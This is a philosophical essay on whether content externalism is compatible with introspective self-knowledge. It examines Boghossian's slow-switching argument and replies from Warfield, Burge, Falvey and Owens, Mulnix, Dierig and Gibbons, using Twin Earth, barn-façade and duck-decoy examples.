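Suppose Sally is on Twin Earth and somebody asks her whether the thought she expressed last year by saying to herself "water is wet" was the same as the thought she expresses with those words today. She says yes. She is wrong, because last year she was on Earth and was thinking about water. Sally lacks comparative knowledge of content, which is knowledge by introspection of whether two of one's thoughts have the same content. Yi credits Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens with distinguishing this from simply knowing the content of one's thought. Boghossian's traveller, S, makes a similar mistake. If someone asked him whether he had recently had thoughts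 involving a concept very like arthritis but distinct from it, he would say no.

In these examples, the traveller fails to compare two thoughts that she had at different times. Henry failed in a different way. He had not yet come across a façade to compare with the barn, but a façade in the same place would have looked no different to him. Similarly, nothing would have seemed different to Sally now if she had been thinking that twater is wet. In this sense she cannot tell her actual situation from a merely possible one.

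A person can have one of these inabilities without the other. Someone who sees two similar shades of paint a week apart may be unable to say whether they were the same, only because she does not remember the first well enough. If she had seen the second shade on the first day instead, it would have looked different. Conversely, a woman who has never left Earth has no past twater thoughts to confuse with her water thoughts. If she says she has meant the same thing by "water" all her life, she is right. But if she had grown up on Twin Earth, everything would have seemed the same to her. So she can no more tell her actual situation from the possible one than Sally can, and premise 2 is equally true of her.

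Premise 1 comes from Goldman, so it concerns possible situations. The traveller's mistakes about her past thoughts are evidence that nothing in her experience distinguishes the two kinds of thought, but they do not by themselves show that she fails Goldman's condition. A compatibilist can accept that she is very bad at comparing her thoughts across the years and still hold that she knows each thought when she has it.

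Yi prefers to state the premise in terms of two thoughts. In one example, a man watches a flying saucer and thinks "That moves fast". A second saucer that looks exactly the same replaces it without his noticing, and he thinks "That moves fast" again. The two thoughts have different contents because they are about different saucers, but he would sincerely say that he had thought the same thing twice. No long stay is necessary here, because what "that" picks out depends on what he is looking at.

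Jessica Brown had described a case like this as one in which the thinker cannot tell her present situation from the alternative. Yi considers this a clear mistake, since people can generally distinguish two experiences that feel the same if one happens later than the other. The man knows that he had two thoughts, one after the other, and is mistaken only in believing that they had the same content. Yi's correction is right if the alternative happens to the thinker at another time, but it does not apply if the alternative is a way things might have been at this very moment, because the time would then be the same in both situations and would not help her tell them apart.

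Whether someone can tell two things apart may also depend on how she thinks of them. Bartholain takes telling things apart to mean actively using one's knowledge that they are distinct, and one can know this under some descriptions but not others. Suppose somebody tells Sally about a liquid that looks and tastes just like the one she calls "water" but is different. She can work out that she is not thinking about the other liquid when she thinks "water is wet". If she is on Earth, the other liquid is twater, so she has in a sense distinguished her thought from a twater thought.

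This does not refute premise 2. On Twin Earth, Sally would reason the same way and arrive at the same words, and there the other liquid would be water. She would be right both times without learning anything about which liquid she was thinking of. Premise 2 has to be about whether she can tell the thoughts apart when she simply thinks "water is wet", without describing either liquid in terms of the other.

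### Replacing the old concept or adding a new one

Nothing so far settles whether Sally keeps her old concept when she acquires the new one. On the replacement reading she loses it, so after long enough on Twin Earth she can no longer think about water. On the addition reading she keeps both, and her word "water" becomes ambiguous. It refers to water when she talks about her childhood on Earth, and to twater when she orders a glass of it on Twin Earth.

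The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes replacement as the default reading, whereas Bartholain says that most externalists favour addition. For simplicity, Boghossian assumed replacement, which he took to be the usual way of telling the story, but he found addition "a lot more interesting". Gibbons also finds addition more interesting, as well as more plausible. It is easy to see how contact with a new liquid could give a person a new concept, but much harder to see how it could take one away. Gibbons gives the example of someone who remembers first swimming in the ocean as a child and how salty the water was. If replacement is right, a few years on Twin Earth would turn this into a false memory of swimming in twater.

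Replacement also seems to raise a problem for the argument, because the traveller can no longer consider the possibility she is supposed to exclude. Once Sally has only the concept of twater, she cannot wonder whether she is thinking about water. Boghossian replies that this does not excuse her from having to exclude it. In a town full of counterfeit money, someone who lacks the concept of counterfeit money is no better placed to know that her coin is a dime than someone who has it. This seems right if knowledge depends on the thinker's actual circumstances. Sally can in any case refer to her old thoughts indirectly, for example as "what I was thinking when I went swimming ten years ago", and she still does not know whether that is what she is thinking now.

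If Sally has both concepts, she can think of the alternative. It is also closer to her actual situation, because she might use "water" to think about either liquid on any given day, so the alternative no longer depends on her captors having moved her at a different time. Premise 3 is easier to defend on this reading.

Addition raises its own difficulty, however. If Sally has both concepts and thinks "water is wet", something must determine which one her thought involves. Boghossian sees no simple answer. The planet she is on cannot settle it alone, since a quick trip does not change what a person is thinking about. How the thought feels, the words she would use for it and its part in her reasoning cannot settle it either, because the story makes all of these the same for both concepts. The question is what determines her thought, not how she could find out. But if it had no answer, she would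 have no definite thought to know or fail to know.

The philosopher Jane Heal has shown how hard it can be to tell which substance a traveller is talking about. Suppose that Sally, now settled on Twin Earth, says that water is the only thing she drinks these days, but that years ago she drank it with gin. Her word "water" seems to refer to twater, because she is talking about what she drinks now. She apparently means the same thing throughout, so her memory must be about twater as well. But we could equally well start with the memory, which seems to be about water because she drank it on Earth, and conclude that she is talking about water throughout.

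According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heal also asks when a switch is complete. If a traveller had to explain what she meant by "water" in her first few days on Twin Earth, she might mention what she bathed in last week, what is in her glass now and what she skated on last winter, and these samples would include both liquids. Heal suggests that the switch is complete once she uses the samples she remembers from the new planet as the standard for what else to call "water". Sanford Goldberg has proposed interpreting a traveller's words by her current surroundings unless there is a special reason not to, such as when she has only just arrived or means to report a particular event on the other planet.

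Bartholain attributes to Heal a third view of slow switching, on which Sally's concept broadens to cover both liquids, much as our concept of jade covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. She would keep this mixed concept when she returned to Earth. Bartholain counts this as a case in which Sally cannot tell her thoughts apart, on the grounds that nobody can tell a thing from itself. But the case would not help an incompatibilist. If "water is wet" expresses the same thought for Sally on both planets, she would not be thinking something else if she were on the other planet. She would be thinking something else only if her captors had never moved her, and nothing in the story suggests that this could easily have happened. The argument therefore needs a traveller who has two distinct concepts, whether one after the other or both at once.

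## The thinker who never left Earth: Warfield's reply

The discrimination argument, as stated above, is about Sally and other travellers. Even if it is sound, it leaves open what people who have never left Earth know about their thoughts. In *Privileged Self-Knowledge and Externalism Are Compatible* (1992), Ted Warfield uses this point to argue that a traveller's ignorance cannot show that externalism and introspective self-knowledge are incompatible.

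### From one possible case to all of them

Warfield first puts Boghossian's argument into numbered steps, which Mulnix reproduces in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*. The premises are much the same as the earlier three, except that the last is conditional: *if* the switching story is actual, then twater thoughts are relevant alternatives to water thoughts. The conclusion is simply that the thinker does not know by introspection what she is thinking.

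Warfield points out that the premises show only that the thinker does not know her own thought if the switching story is true of her. To conclude that she does not know it, Boghossian would have to add that somebody really is moving her between planets. Externalism does not imply that, since it could be true in a universe with only one inhabited planet.

Symbols make the gap easier to see. Let ◇ mean "it is possible that" and □ mean "it is necessary that". E stands for "content externalism is true", and K, as before, for "she knows by introspection that she is thinking that water is wet". An incompatibilist claims that E and K cannot both be true:

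¬◇(E ∧ K), or equivalently □(E → ¬K)

The traveller's case supports something much weaker:

◇(E ∧ ¬K)

A possible case of externalism without self-knowledge does not rule out cases of externalism with it, just as the possibility of owning a car without a driving licence does not rule out having both. Sally might have led either of two lives, with externalism true in both. In the first, her captors move her back and forth and she does not know what she is thinking, which makes ◇(E ∧ ¬K) true. In the second, nobody ever moves her and she does know, which makes ◇(E ∧ K) true, and a compatibilist claims only this second possibility.

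The traveller's case refutes □(E → K), the claim that externalism guarantees introspective knowledge. Warfield accepts this and thinks it is no problem for compatibilists. Mulnix attributes to Warfield the stronger view that twater thoughts are never relevant, even for travellers, but Warfield's reply does not depend on that view.

Whether the concession is harmless depends on what we expected of self-knowledge. Someone might hold that every thinker, in any circumstances, can know by introspection what she is thinking. That view amounts to □K, and ◇(E ∧ ¬K) contradicts it. Jackman observes in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that this is a substantial result, because it rules out the usual Cartesian picture of how we know our minds.

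Boghossian's own view was more modest, and it allows that a thinker could lose some self-knowledge because of secret journeys between planets. Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, notes that Burge offered the story as a bare possibility, whereas Boghossian asked readers to suppose that Twin Earth actually exists. Boghossian needed that supposition to make twater thoughts relevant, but it also limits his result to worlds that contain such a planet and people who are taken there.

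### Why Adam may know

Adam, the man in Burge's story who hopes there is some water within twenty miles, has never left Earth. Like Sally, he cannot tell a thought about water from a thought about twater, but this counts against his knowing what he thinks only if the twater situation is in R, the set of relevant alternatives. For someone living an ordinary life, it does not seem to be. Jackman compares this to knowing one's parents by sight. A man can know that his parents are in the room even though he would not notice if someone had swapped them for their counterparts from Twin Earth.

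Passing the test does not mean that Adam knows what he is thinking, because the discrimination condition is necessary for knowledge but may not be sufficient. Warfield has removed one reason for believing ¬◇(E ∧ K) without proving ◇(E ∧ K), which would require some account of *how* Adam knows. Gallegos makes a similar complaint about several other replies to Boghossian, who had hoped that seeing where self-knowledge fails would help us understand where it succeeds. Blocking the argument does not provide that understanding, though we do learn from Warfield's reply that a thinker is safe from this particular threat if no look-alike thought is relevant for her.

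### Three tests of relevance

What, then, makes a look-alike thought relevant? Philosophers writing about slow switching have appealed to at least three different things.

One way an alternative can become relevant is by being common nearby. Jackman describes some incompatibilists who extend the example of counterfeit coins. If counterfeits are common enough, they are relevant even in a shop where every coin happens to be genuine. By the same reasoning, if thoughts often changed their content unnoticed, look-alike thoughts would be relevant even for someone whose own thoughts had never changed.

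Another criterion is what could easily have happened, which Stubbs uses to separate Sally from someone who has always lived on Earth. Sally could very easily have been on Twin Earth, thinking that twater is wet, whereas a lifelong resident of Earth could have been in that position only through an extraordinary intervention.

The remaining test is personal history. Yi argues that the twater thought is relevant for Sally because she has traveled between the two planets.

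On all of these tests, twater thoughts are irrelevant for Adam as described so far. The tests disagree only in stranger cases. In one, captors have secretly moved all hundred left-handed people in Adam's town of a thousand to Twin Earth and would never take anyone else. Adam is right-handed. In another, captors who had never moved anybody tossed a coin two years ago to decide whether to send Adam to Twin Earth for good. It came up heads, so he stayed home and they abandoned the scheme. In a third, Sally's captors brought her home permanently twenty years ago, as they had always planned, and her old concept of twater has since disappeared. In the table, "yes" means that twater thoughts are relevant on that test.

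| Thinker | Is switching common nearby? | Could the thinker easily have been thinking about twater? | Has the thinker lived on both planets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, where nobody moves anyone | No | No | No |
| Adam, in the town whose left-handers have all travelled | Yes | No | No |
| Adam, spared by a coin toss | No | Yes | No |
| Sally, home for twenty years | No | No | Yes |

Henry's case counts against the test of personal history. Goldman thought the façades were relevant even though Henry had not yet come across one, so his past was no different from any other driver's. An incompatibilist who takes premise 1 from Goldman cannot easily add that only a thinker's own past matters.

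It also suggests that what is common nearby matters only because of what it makes likely. If all the façades in Henry's district stood on a private estate that he could never have entered, they would be as numerous as before, but we would be much less tempted to say that he does not know a barn when he sees one. Keith Butler, who defends the test of what is common, seems to agree about why it works. In a passage that Jackman quotes, Butler says that things which tend to occur are relevant because their prevalence indicates that they "might easily have occurred".

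Making twater thoughts relevant by making twater common raises another difficulty. Sarah Sawyer, whom Mulnix quotes, suggests that if look-alike substances were all around us, our words for them might simply describe how they look and taste. "Water" would then apply to both liquids, and we would no longer have two thoughts to confuse.

The remaining test is what could easily have happened. It explains the barn cases best, but it is vague. Mulnix asks whether façades would be relevant if they were all two miles away, and nobody has a precise answer. For thoughts, which change slowly after a move, we would also have to decide how far back to look.

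If the discrimination condition is correct, the test has the surprising result that even the Adam whom the coin toss spared does not know by introspection that he is thinking about water. He has never left Earth, and nothing unusual has ever happened to him, but he could easily have been thinking about twater today. Most people escape this result because nobody has come close to moving them, not simply because they have stayed on Earth.

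### Real switches and nearby worlds

Peter Ludlow replied in 1995 that switches happen in ordinary life, because people often move between communities that use the same word for different things, as Britain and America do with "chicory". If Burge is right that a community helps to fix what its members think, people who move may have their thoughts change without noticing. Warfield answered in 1997 that this would show only that in one possible world, our own, externalism is true and people lack introspective self-knowledge. To prove externalism incompatible with such knowledge, Ludlow would have to show that no possible world contains both. Stubbs calls the answer bizarre and "a considerable retreat", since compatibilists should want to show that people actually know their own thoughts. Warfield is right about the logic, but his answer leaves open whether people in our world have this knowledge.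 For that question, it matters how common such switches are, and Jackman thinks they are rarer than Ludlow supposes.

Mulnix, who defends incompatibilism, agrees with Ludlow's further reply that compatibilists must concede if externalism and self-knowledge conflict in any *nearby* world. She relies on the view that whether a belief is justified depends partly on what would have happened in situations close to the actual one. She therefore argues that if look-alike thoughts are relevant in a world very like ours, they undermine people's justification here as well.

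This is too quick, because several small steps can add up to a large one. Write N(*w*) for the set of situations that could easily have come about if *w* were actual, and *t* for the situation in which Adam is thinking about twater. Even if N(*a*) contains a world *w* in which captors are choosing their victims by lot, and N(*w*) contains *t*, it does not follow that N(*a*) contains *t*. Perhaps the captors could easily have set up their scheme, and once they had, they could easily have picked Adam, but it might still take too much bad luck for both to happen. Likewise, whether the façades two miles away threaten a driver's knowledge of the barn in front of him depends on whether he could easily have made the whole detour and stopped at a façade, not just on whether each part of the journey would have been easy once he had completed the part before it.

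Even without this problem, an argument from nearby worlds would not establish ¬◇(E ∧ K), which is a claim about every possible world, including distant ones. At most, it might show that people like us do not know our thoughts by introspection.

### Is Adam's knowledge still privileged?

Mulnix's more important objection concerns the thinker who never moves, or moves too quickly for her thoughts to change. Mulnix accepts that twater thoughts are not relevant in this case, and that externalism then does not seem to conflict with such a thinker's self-knowledge. But she questions whether this self-knowledge has the privilege it was supposed to have. Adam's introspective evidence would be the same if he were thinking about twater, so it does not settle by itself what he is thinking. It can give him only defeasible justification, which further information could take away. Mulnix considers this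 too weak to be what people ordinarily mean by self-knowledge.

Mulnix presents compatibilists with a dilemma. They might follow Burge and hold that the way we think about our own thoughts guarantees self-knowledge. Mulnix objects that this leaves no room for mistakes, and that it secures only the content of a thought, without showing that the thinker believes it rather than, say, fears it. Alternatively, they might treat a belief about one's own thought as a separate state that needs its own justification. Relevant alternatives then become a problem, and externalists can offer at most justification that could be lost. Mulnix allows that externalism is compatible with a sufficiently weak account of self-knowledge, but thinks such an account gives up too much.

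It is not clear that the loss is serious by her own standards. At the start of the paper, she lists what different accounts of self-knowledge have in common, including a presumption in favour of what a person says about her own thoughts, which "need not be infallible". Further information can overturn a presumption, so Adam seems to have what the list requires.

Mulnix's argument is stronger against people who hold a strict view of justification. Internalists about justification, who need not be internalists about content, hold that whatever justifies a belief must lie within the believer. Mulnix argues that, on a strict version of this view, an inner state cannot justify Adam's belief about his thought if it would also accompany a false belief of that kind. Warfield's reply then does not help Adam, because the absence of captors is a fact about the world outside him. But this requirement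 would also prevent Henry from knowing that he sees a barn in an ordinary district. It is therefore a problem for most knowledge of the world, not only for externalism about content.

Someone who accepts defeasible evidence about barns may still expect something better for her own thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a complaint like this to Sanford Goldberg. Following Descartes, many people feel that they could still know what they were thinking even if an evil demon were deceiving them about everything outside their minds. On replies that appeal to relevance, self-knowledge is less secure than this. Adam would lose his knowledge if captors began choosing their victims by lot, even if they never chose him and nothing in his mind changed.

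How much Adam has lost depends on what "privileged" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by Byrne, distinguishes being better placed than other people to know one's thoughts from knowing them in a way that other people cannot use. In an ordinary life, Adam can have both advantages. He does not need to watch his own behaviour to find out what he thinks, and nobody else is better placed to know it. But he has no guarantee that he would know his thoughts in all surroundings.

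Sally's position is worse. Her captors keep a record of where she has been living, so when she says "water is wet" they can work out which liquid she is thinking about. They are better placed than she is to know this. Stubbs suggests that people have confused the claim that we know our thoughts without investigating the world with the claim that we know them better than others do, and that only the second is beyond serious doubt. But Sally's case gives some reason to doubt the second claim too.

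Jackman argues that giving up externalism would not restore the guarantee. On the externalist view, Burge's arthritis patient had the same concept before and after his doctor corrected him. Internalists about content typically say he began with a different concept, one that covers ailments of the thigh, and acquired the doctor's concept when he accepted the correction. But the patient would say he used to believe, wrongly, that he had arthritis in his thigh. If the internalist is right, the patient has misidentified his own earlier thought.

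Most people would accept correction from experts about many words. Jackman argues that if look-alike concepts can be relevant before a switch happens, then the concepts we would acquire by accepting correction can be relevant before anyone corrects us. Internalists would then have at least as much trouble as externalists. Self-knowledge can also fail if externalism is false, or in symbols ◇(¬E ∧ ¬K), so the fact that it can fail if externalism is true is no reason to prefer internalism.

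The two cases differ slightly, because the patient remembers the conversation in which his use of the word changed and, with some thought, could wonder whether his concept changed too, while Sally has no such clue. Jackman's argument also depends on how internalists describe the correction. Some say that a person who accepts a correction thinks only that her old way of speaking communicated poorly, not that her old belief was false. Jackman finds this implausible as a claim about how people see themselves.

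### Dierig on several versions of the argument

The philosopher Simon Dierig agrees that Boghossian's argument fails, but for different reasons. One is that an alternative to a belief must be a possibility incompatible with it. Thinking that twater is wet is compatible with thinking that water is wet, because if Sally has both concepts, she might think both thoughts. So the first is not an alternative to the second, let alone a relevant one, and the argument fails if it assumes otherwise.

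An incompatibilist can repair the argument by adding the word "instead", as premise 3 does in the version given earlier. Sally must then rule out the possibility that she is thinking that twater is wet and is *not* thinking that water is wet. Dierig denies that incompatibilists' usual reasons for premise 2 are good enough to support a repaired argument. Against one version, Dierig argues that either premise 2 lacks support in this way or the possibility of thinking the twater thought instead of the water thought is not relevant. Dierig also denies that the argument would be saved by closure, the principle that if we know one thing and know that another follows from it, we can know the other too.

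Dierig concludes that compatibilists can dismiss arguments like Boghossian's without deciding how self-knowledge works or what slow switching does to a person's concepts. That seems too optimistic, because we can't easily judge whether the "instead" possibility is relevant without knowing whether Sally's new concept replaces the old one or she has both.

Dierig is also dissatisfied with the most popular reply to the argument, examined in detail in *The Discrimination Argument and the Standard Strategy* (Dierig 2014). That reply rejects premise 1 and relies on Burge's point that some second-order judgements are self-verifying, meaning that making them makes them true. Suppose Sally judges that she is thinking that water is wet. She has to think that water is wet to make this judgement, so it cannot be false. If a process that never produces false beliefs is reliable, and reliability is enough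 for knowledge, then she knows what she is thinking even though she cannot exclude the alternative.

One problem with the reply is that most of our beliefs about our own minds can be mistaken. "I am thinking that water is wet" may be true whenever someone judges it, but "I believe that water is wet" is not. Defenders sometimes fall back on another of Burge's ideas, that the surroundings that determine what a person believes also determine what she believes she believes. On this view, if she moved to Twin Earth and came to have beliefs about twater, she would not mistake them for beliefs about water.

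Dierig accepts this but points out that mistakes can have other causes. A man's surroundings might stay the same while he stops being disposed to agree that water is wet and comes to believe instead that London is pretty. Burge's idea does not rule out that he still believes that he believes that water is wet. Burge has therefore not shown that our beliefs about our own beliefs are reliable, let alone infallible.

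The other problem is that a belief can be infallible without being knowledge. Dierig borrows an example from Gibbons about Harry, an insecure student who has been reading Descartes. Harry has decided that a person can understand a proposition only by grasping it through "the natural light of reason". Whenever he tries, he sees no light, and he begins to suspect that he is incapable of thinking. Ashamed, he daydreams about how nice it would be to think. Now and then he briefly believes that he is thinking, but soon dismisses the idea as wishful.

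Harry's momentary beliefs are true and could not have been false, but they do not seem to be knowledge. Goldberg suggested that second-order judgements of this kind are knowledge because we can also recognise, just by reflecting, that they must be true. Dierig replies that Harry could recognise this too, if he thought about it, and his beliefs would still not be knowledge. Requiring the thinker to base her belief on a justification does not help either, since people do not normally have reasons for saying what they are thinking, and it would be odd to ask for them.

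Harry's case shows that infallibility is not enough for knowledge, but he fails to know for an obvious reason. He holds a theory that implies he cannot think, and he gives up each true belief almost as soon as he forms it. Sally has no such theory, and she keeps believing her judgments about her thoughts. If she does not know what she is thinking, it must be for some other reason.

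## Ducks and decoys: a belief that changes with the thought it reports

Suppose Sally's captors toss a coin every month to decide where she will live, so that she could easily have been thinking about twater today. Warfield's reply does not help her, because for her the twater thought is a relevant alternative. Michaelian (2009), in *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, argues that externalists still need an answer for thinkers like her. Ludlow may be right that ordinary people go through slow switches, and a theory of self-knowledge should not depend on settling whether he is.

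Several compatibilists accept that the alternative is relevant but argue that Sally still knows what she is thinking. They say her belief about her thought changes whenever the thought does, so she is right about what she is thinking even though she does not notice the change.

### Judgements that make themselves true

Burge starts from a fuller version of Descartes's "I am thinking", such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." Suppose Sally judges this on Earth. She cannot ascribe the thought that water is wet to herself without thinking it, just as nobody can write down the whole sentence without writing "water is wet". She judges only that she is having that thought, so making the judgement makes it true. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* quotes Burge as saying that getting the right thought is "simply a matter of thinking the thought in the relevant reflexive way".

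Now suppose that her captors had moved her two years ago. She would make her judgement in the same words, but the thought inside it would be that twater is wet. She would be having that thought, and she would also be ascribing it to herself. Let T(*c*) mean that she is thinking a thought with content *c*, and J(*c*) that she judges that she is thinking it. Because the judgement contains the thought, the following is true for every content *c*:

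□(J(*c*) → T(*c*))

The thought Sally has is the same thought she ascribes to herself, so its content is the same in both cases, whatever determines that content. Even if her surroundings determine whether *c* concerns water or twater, they cannot make her have a thought about one and ascribe to herself a thought about the other.

Burge sees two differences between perception and knowledge of one's own thoughts. First, a barn can stand in a field without anyone judging that it is there, and someone can judge that it is there when it is not. Second, any passer-by can look at the barn, but only Sally can make a judgement about her thought by thinking it.

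According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments*, T. Parent argues that the phrase "with this very thought" does not show that the judgement is tied to the thought that water is wet, though it seems to, because a judgement that refers to itself is tied only to itself. Parent would drop the phrase, since it is enough that the judgement contains the thought. *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge* (Kraay 2002) accordingly calls Burge's account the inclusion theory.

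The guarantee covers only a narrow range of judgements. "Thinking" here means only having the content in mind, whether Sally believes that water is wet, doubts it or merely supposes it. If she judges that she is *afraid* that water has got into the cellar, she could be mistaken, because judging that one is afraid does not make one afraid. The guarantee also does not cover the beliefs and desires that a person has even when she is asleep. If Sally judges that she was thinking yesterday that water is wet, her judgement contains a thought she is having today, but this does not guarantee that she had the thought yesterday.

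Even a gap of a few seconds matters. Suppose Sally is staring at the tap and a friend asks what she is thinking. "That the water looks cloudy," she replies. Her friend wanted to know about her thought before the question, and Burge's formula leaves open whether that thought has the same content as the one in her reply. If one concept takes months to replace another, the two thoughts will almost certainly match. But if Sally has both concepts, she might in principle have used one before the question and the other in her answer.

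So Burge's guarantee does not cover most of what people want to know about their own minds. It could still defeat the discrimination argument, which concludes that Sally knows none of her water thoughts by introspection. If even one self-verifying judgement were knowledge, that conclusion would be false.

Harry's daydreams about thinking show that a judgement can be infallible without being knowledge. Burge later argued that we have an entitlement to such judgements, a kind of warrant that requires no argument from us. People sometimes reason critically, asking whether their reasons for a belief are good. They could not do this without knowing what their reasons were, so Burge holds that critical reasoning entitles them to their judgements about their thoughts. Christopher Peacocke has asked whether the explanation runs the other way, so that we can use the judgements in critical reasoning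 only because we were already entitled to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is not obvious why Sally would keep the entitlement through her journeys, since she would examine her reasons with the same confidence whether or not she was entitled to it.

### Falvey and Owens: what the traveller does not know

In *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Skepticism* (1994), Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens conceded to incompatibilists that Sally lacks comparative knowledge of content, but denied that anyone needs it to know what they are thinking now. Gibbons reports that they found it implausible that introspection provides comparative knowledge, whether or not externalism is true.

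Everyday examples support them. "Furze" and "gorse" are two names for one prickly shrub. A woman who learned the words on different walks may know that she thinks furze is prickly and that she thinks gorse is prickly, but be unable to say whether she has one belief or two. Some philosophers would say she has two, since she could give up one and keep the other. But she cannot settle that dispute by introspection, and it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't know what she thinks about furze until somebody settles it. Gibbons makes a similar point about knowledge of the world. I can know that one glass contains water and that another contains H2O without knowing that they contain the same liquid.

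This concession does not answer the discrimination argument, because premise 1 concerns what Sally might have been thinking at this moment, not what she thought last year. Falvey and Owens therefore also asked how a relevant alternative prevents someone from knowing something. Suppose *q* is a relevant alternative to *p*. They considered two principles:

- **The evidence principle.** If the evidence on which she bases her belief that *p* is compatible with *q*, she does not know that *p*.
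- **The belief principle.** If her justification is such that she would still believe *p* if *q* were true, she does not know that *p*.

On either principle, Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn. His view from the road does not rule out a façade, and if he had been looking at one, he would still have believed it was a barn.

The principles give different results in Sally's case. Her feelings, images and inner words would all have been the same if she had been thinking about twater. If these are her evidence, then according to the evidence principle she does not know what she is thinking. Michaelian quotes a passage in which Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye use this principle to set out the argument. In their version, the traveller's "introspective evidence" fits both thoughts and so does not exclude either. But if Sally had been thinking that twater is wet, she would have believed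 that she was thinking that twater is wet, not that water is wet. The belief principle therefore gives no reason to deny that she knows what she is thinking.

Larkin (2002), in *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge*, quotes Falvey and Owens's explanation that externalism applies to thoughts about thoughts as well as to thoughts about the world. If nobody can think that water is wet without the right kind of surroundings, nobody can think that she is thinking it without them either. Falvey and Owens concluded that externalism does not make it possible to mistake a water thought for a twater thought.

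So an incompatibilist needs the evidence principle or something like it, but Henry's case does not support that principle over the belief principle. Goldman's final account of perceptual knowledge is closer to the belief principle, because it counts only alternatives in which the person would hold the same belief and be wrong.

Still, the evidence principle expresses a reasonable worry. Falvey and Owens themselves asked how someone could always be right about the contents of her beliefs when her introspective evidence does not settle them. Gibbons quotes the question and says that they did not discuss it. He answers that Sally does not need evidence of that kind. If evidence consists of premises for a conclusion she draws, she has to believe the premises. But a hope that it will rain can justify someone in believing that she hopes it will rain, even though hoping for rain is not believing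 anything about it.

One could instead count the thought itself as evidence. Sally's evidence would then exclude the alternative, because she cannot be thinking that water is wet while thinking only that twater is wet. The evidence principle counts against her only if her evidence is limited to what the two thoughts have in common. An incompatibilist might defend that limit by saying that a person's evidence includes only what she can tell she has. But that comes close to assuming premise 1, which the principle was supposed to support.

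Mahmoud Morvarid, whom Gallegos lists with Falvey and Owens among the argument's critics, asks which principle the argument relies on. He rejected two suggestions from the literature as implausible and concluded that the argument fails at the outset. Incompatibilists then have to support the argument some other way, but his objection doesn't show that they can't. They could propose another principle, or defend the first version of Goldman's condition directly, without deriving it from anything more general.

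### A duck on a pond

Gibbons explains the difference between Henry and Sally with another example based on Goldman's. You are sitting by a pond and see a duck. The light is good, you are paying attention, and you are familiar with ducks. But there are decoys nearby. Do you know that there is a duck in front of you?

According to Gibbons, whether you know that the duck you see is a duck depends on what you would have believed if a decoy had been there instead. If the decoys are lifelike, you would have taken it for a duck, so you are right about the real one only by accident. If they are crude, you would have recognized the decoy, so you do know that the real one is a duck. You can know this without reasoning about decoys or even being aware that there are any.

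Gibbons thinks the phrase "ruling out" made the argument look stronger than it was. Boghossian said that the traveller must rule out the alternative, and inferred that he must "reason his way to a conclusion about his thought". But you don't rule out anything by reasoning when you look at a duck on the pond with crude decoys. Boghossian also held that an alternative can be relevant even if the thinker has never heard of it. Gibbons replies that facts about what the thinker would have believed are just as objective, so they can support her knowledge even if she has never considered them.

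For Sally, the two possibilities are these:

- If she had been thinking about twater, she would have *falsely* believed that she was thinking about water.
- If she had been thinking about twater, she would have *correctly* believed that she was thinking about twater.

Gibbons argues that the first is false and the second is true. He concludes that her situation is like yours when the decoys are crude, and that she knows what she is thinking.

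To compare the cases under the four conditions on knowledge, suppose the pond has four ducks and six decoys, and you could just as easily have sat down in front of any of them. If you had not been facing a duck, you would have been facing a decoy. Suppose also that Sally's journeys happen to follow the 25-month pattern described earlier, and that once a month she makes a self-verifying judgement in the words "I am thinking that water is wet".

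| Condition | Duck among lifelike decoys | Duck among crude decoys | Sally's judgement about her thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Not met: a decoy would look the same | Met | Not met: a twater thought would feel the same |
| Tracking | Not met: you would still believe it was a duck | Met | Met: she would believe she was thinking about twater |
| Safety | Not met: you would be wrong in six of the ten situations | Met | Met: she could not easily have judged falsely |
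| Process reliability | 4 of 10 right (40%) | 10 of 10 right (100%) | 25 of 25 right (100%) |

Sally does much worse when she talks about the world. If she also points to her glass once a month and says "That's water", she is wrong for three months after each of her two moves and right in the other 19, or 76% of the time. During those six months, her concept does not match the liquid in front of her, though it still matches the concept in her judgement about her own thought.

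The table also shows where an incompatibilist can resist. When the decoys are crude, you get everything right because decoys and ducks look different to you. Sally also gets everything right, although nothing seems different to her. Gibbons says this is no accident, because her thoughts are systematically connected to her beliefs about them. Someone who thinks that a knower must be able to notice the difference will reply that Sally fails the one condition that matters. The duck cases don't settle this, because in each of them you meet either all four conditions or none. Jessica Brown has used the example of a birdwatcher to question whether reliability is enough without discrimination.

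Burge's formula does not fully support Gibbons's second claim about Sally. It shows that if she judges that she is thinking something, she is thinking it, but not that she would have formed any belief about her thought if she had been thinking about twater. Gibbons therefore needs an account of how a thought gives rise to a belief about it.

### How a belief inherits its content

Gibbons suggests that a thought is conscious partly because it causes the thinker to believe that she is having it. If it occurs to Sally that the bath is running over, this causes her to believe that it has occurred to her. On this view, having a conscious thought guarantees the belief that one is having it, which is the reverse of Burge's claim that making the judgement guarantees that one has the thought.

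Gibbons gives two examples to show why the thought has to cause the belief about it. Someone might read Freud and come to believe that she has a certain unconscious desire, or a neuroscientist might implant that belief in her brain. Even if she has the desire, neither event makes it conscious, because the desire did not cause her belief about it. He adds that the belief is usually not conscious itself. Otherwise, it would have to cause a conscious belief about itself, which would cause another, and so on forever.

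A conscious thought also largely determines what the resulting belief is about. If Sally wants the water to boil, her desire causes her to believe that she wants the water to boil. Gibbons says that this belief *inherits* the concepts of water and boiling from the desire. It cannot inherit the concept of wanting, because her desire is not itself about wanting. His account therefore explains how we know the contents of our thoughts, but not how we know whether they are beliefs, desires or fears.

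He compares this with action. A woman is walking around her kitchen looking for water. She does not need to examine her intentions to make sure she is looking for water rather than something else. Her walking counts as a search for water because her intention to find water makes her walk around.

The comparison suggests an answer to Boghossian's example of the coins that look alike. Inspecting a thought may not reveal its content, but Sally's belief gets its content directly from the thought that causes it, not from an inspection. Whatever gave the thought its content has already done so by the time the thought causes the belief.

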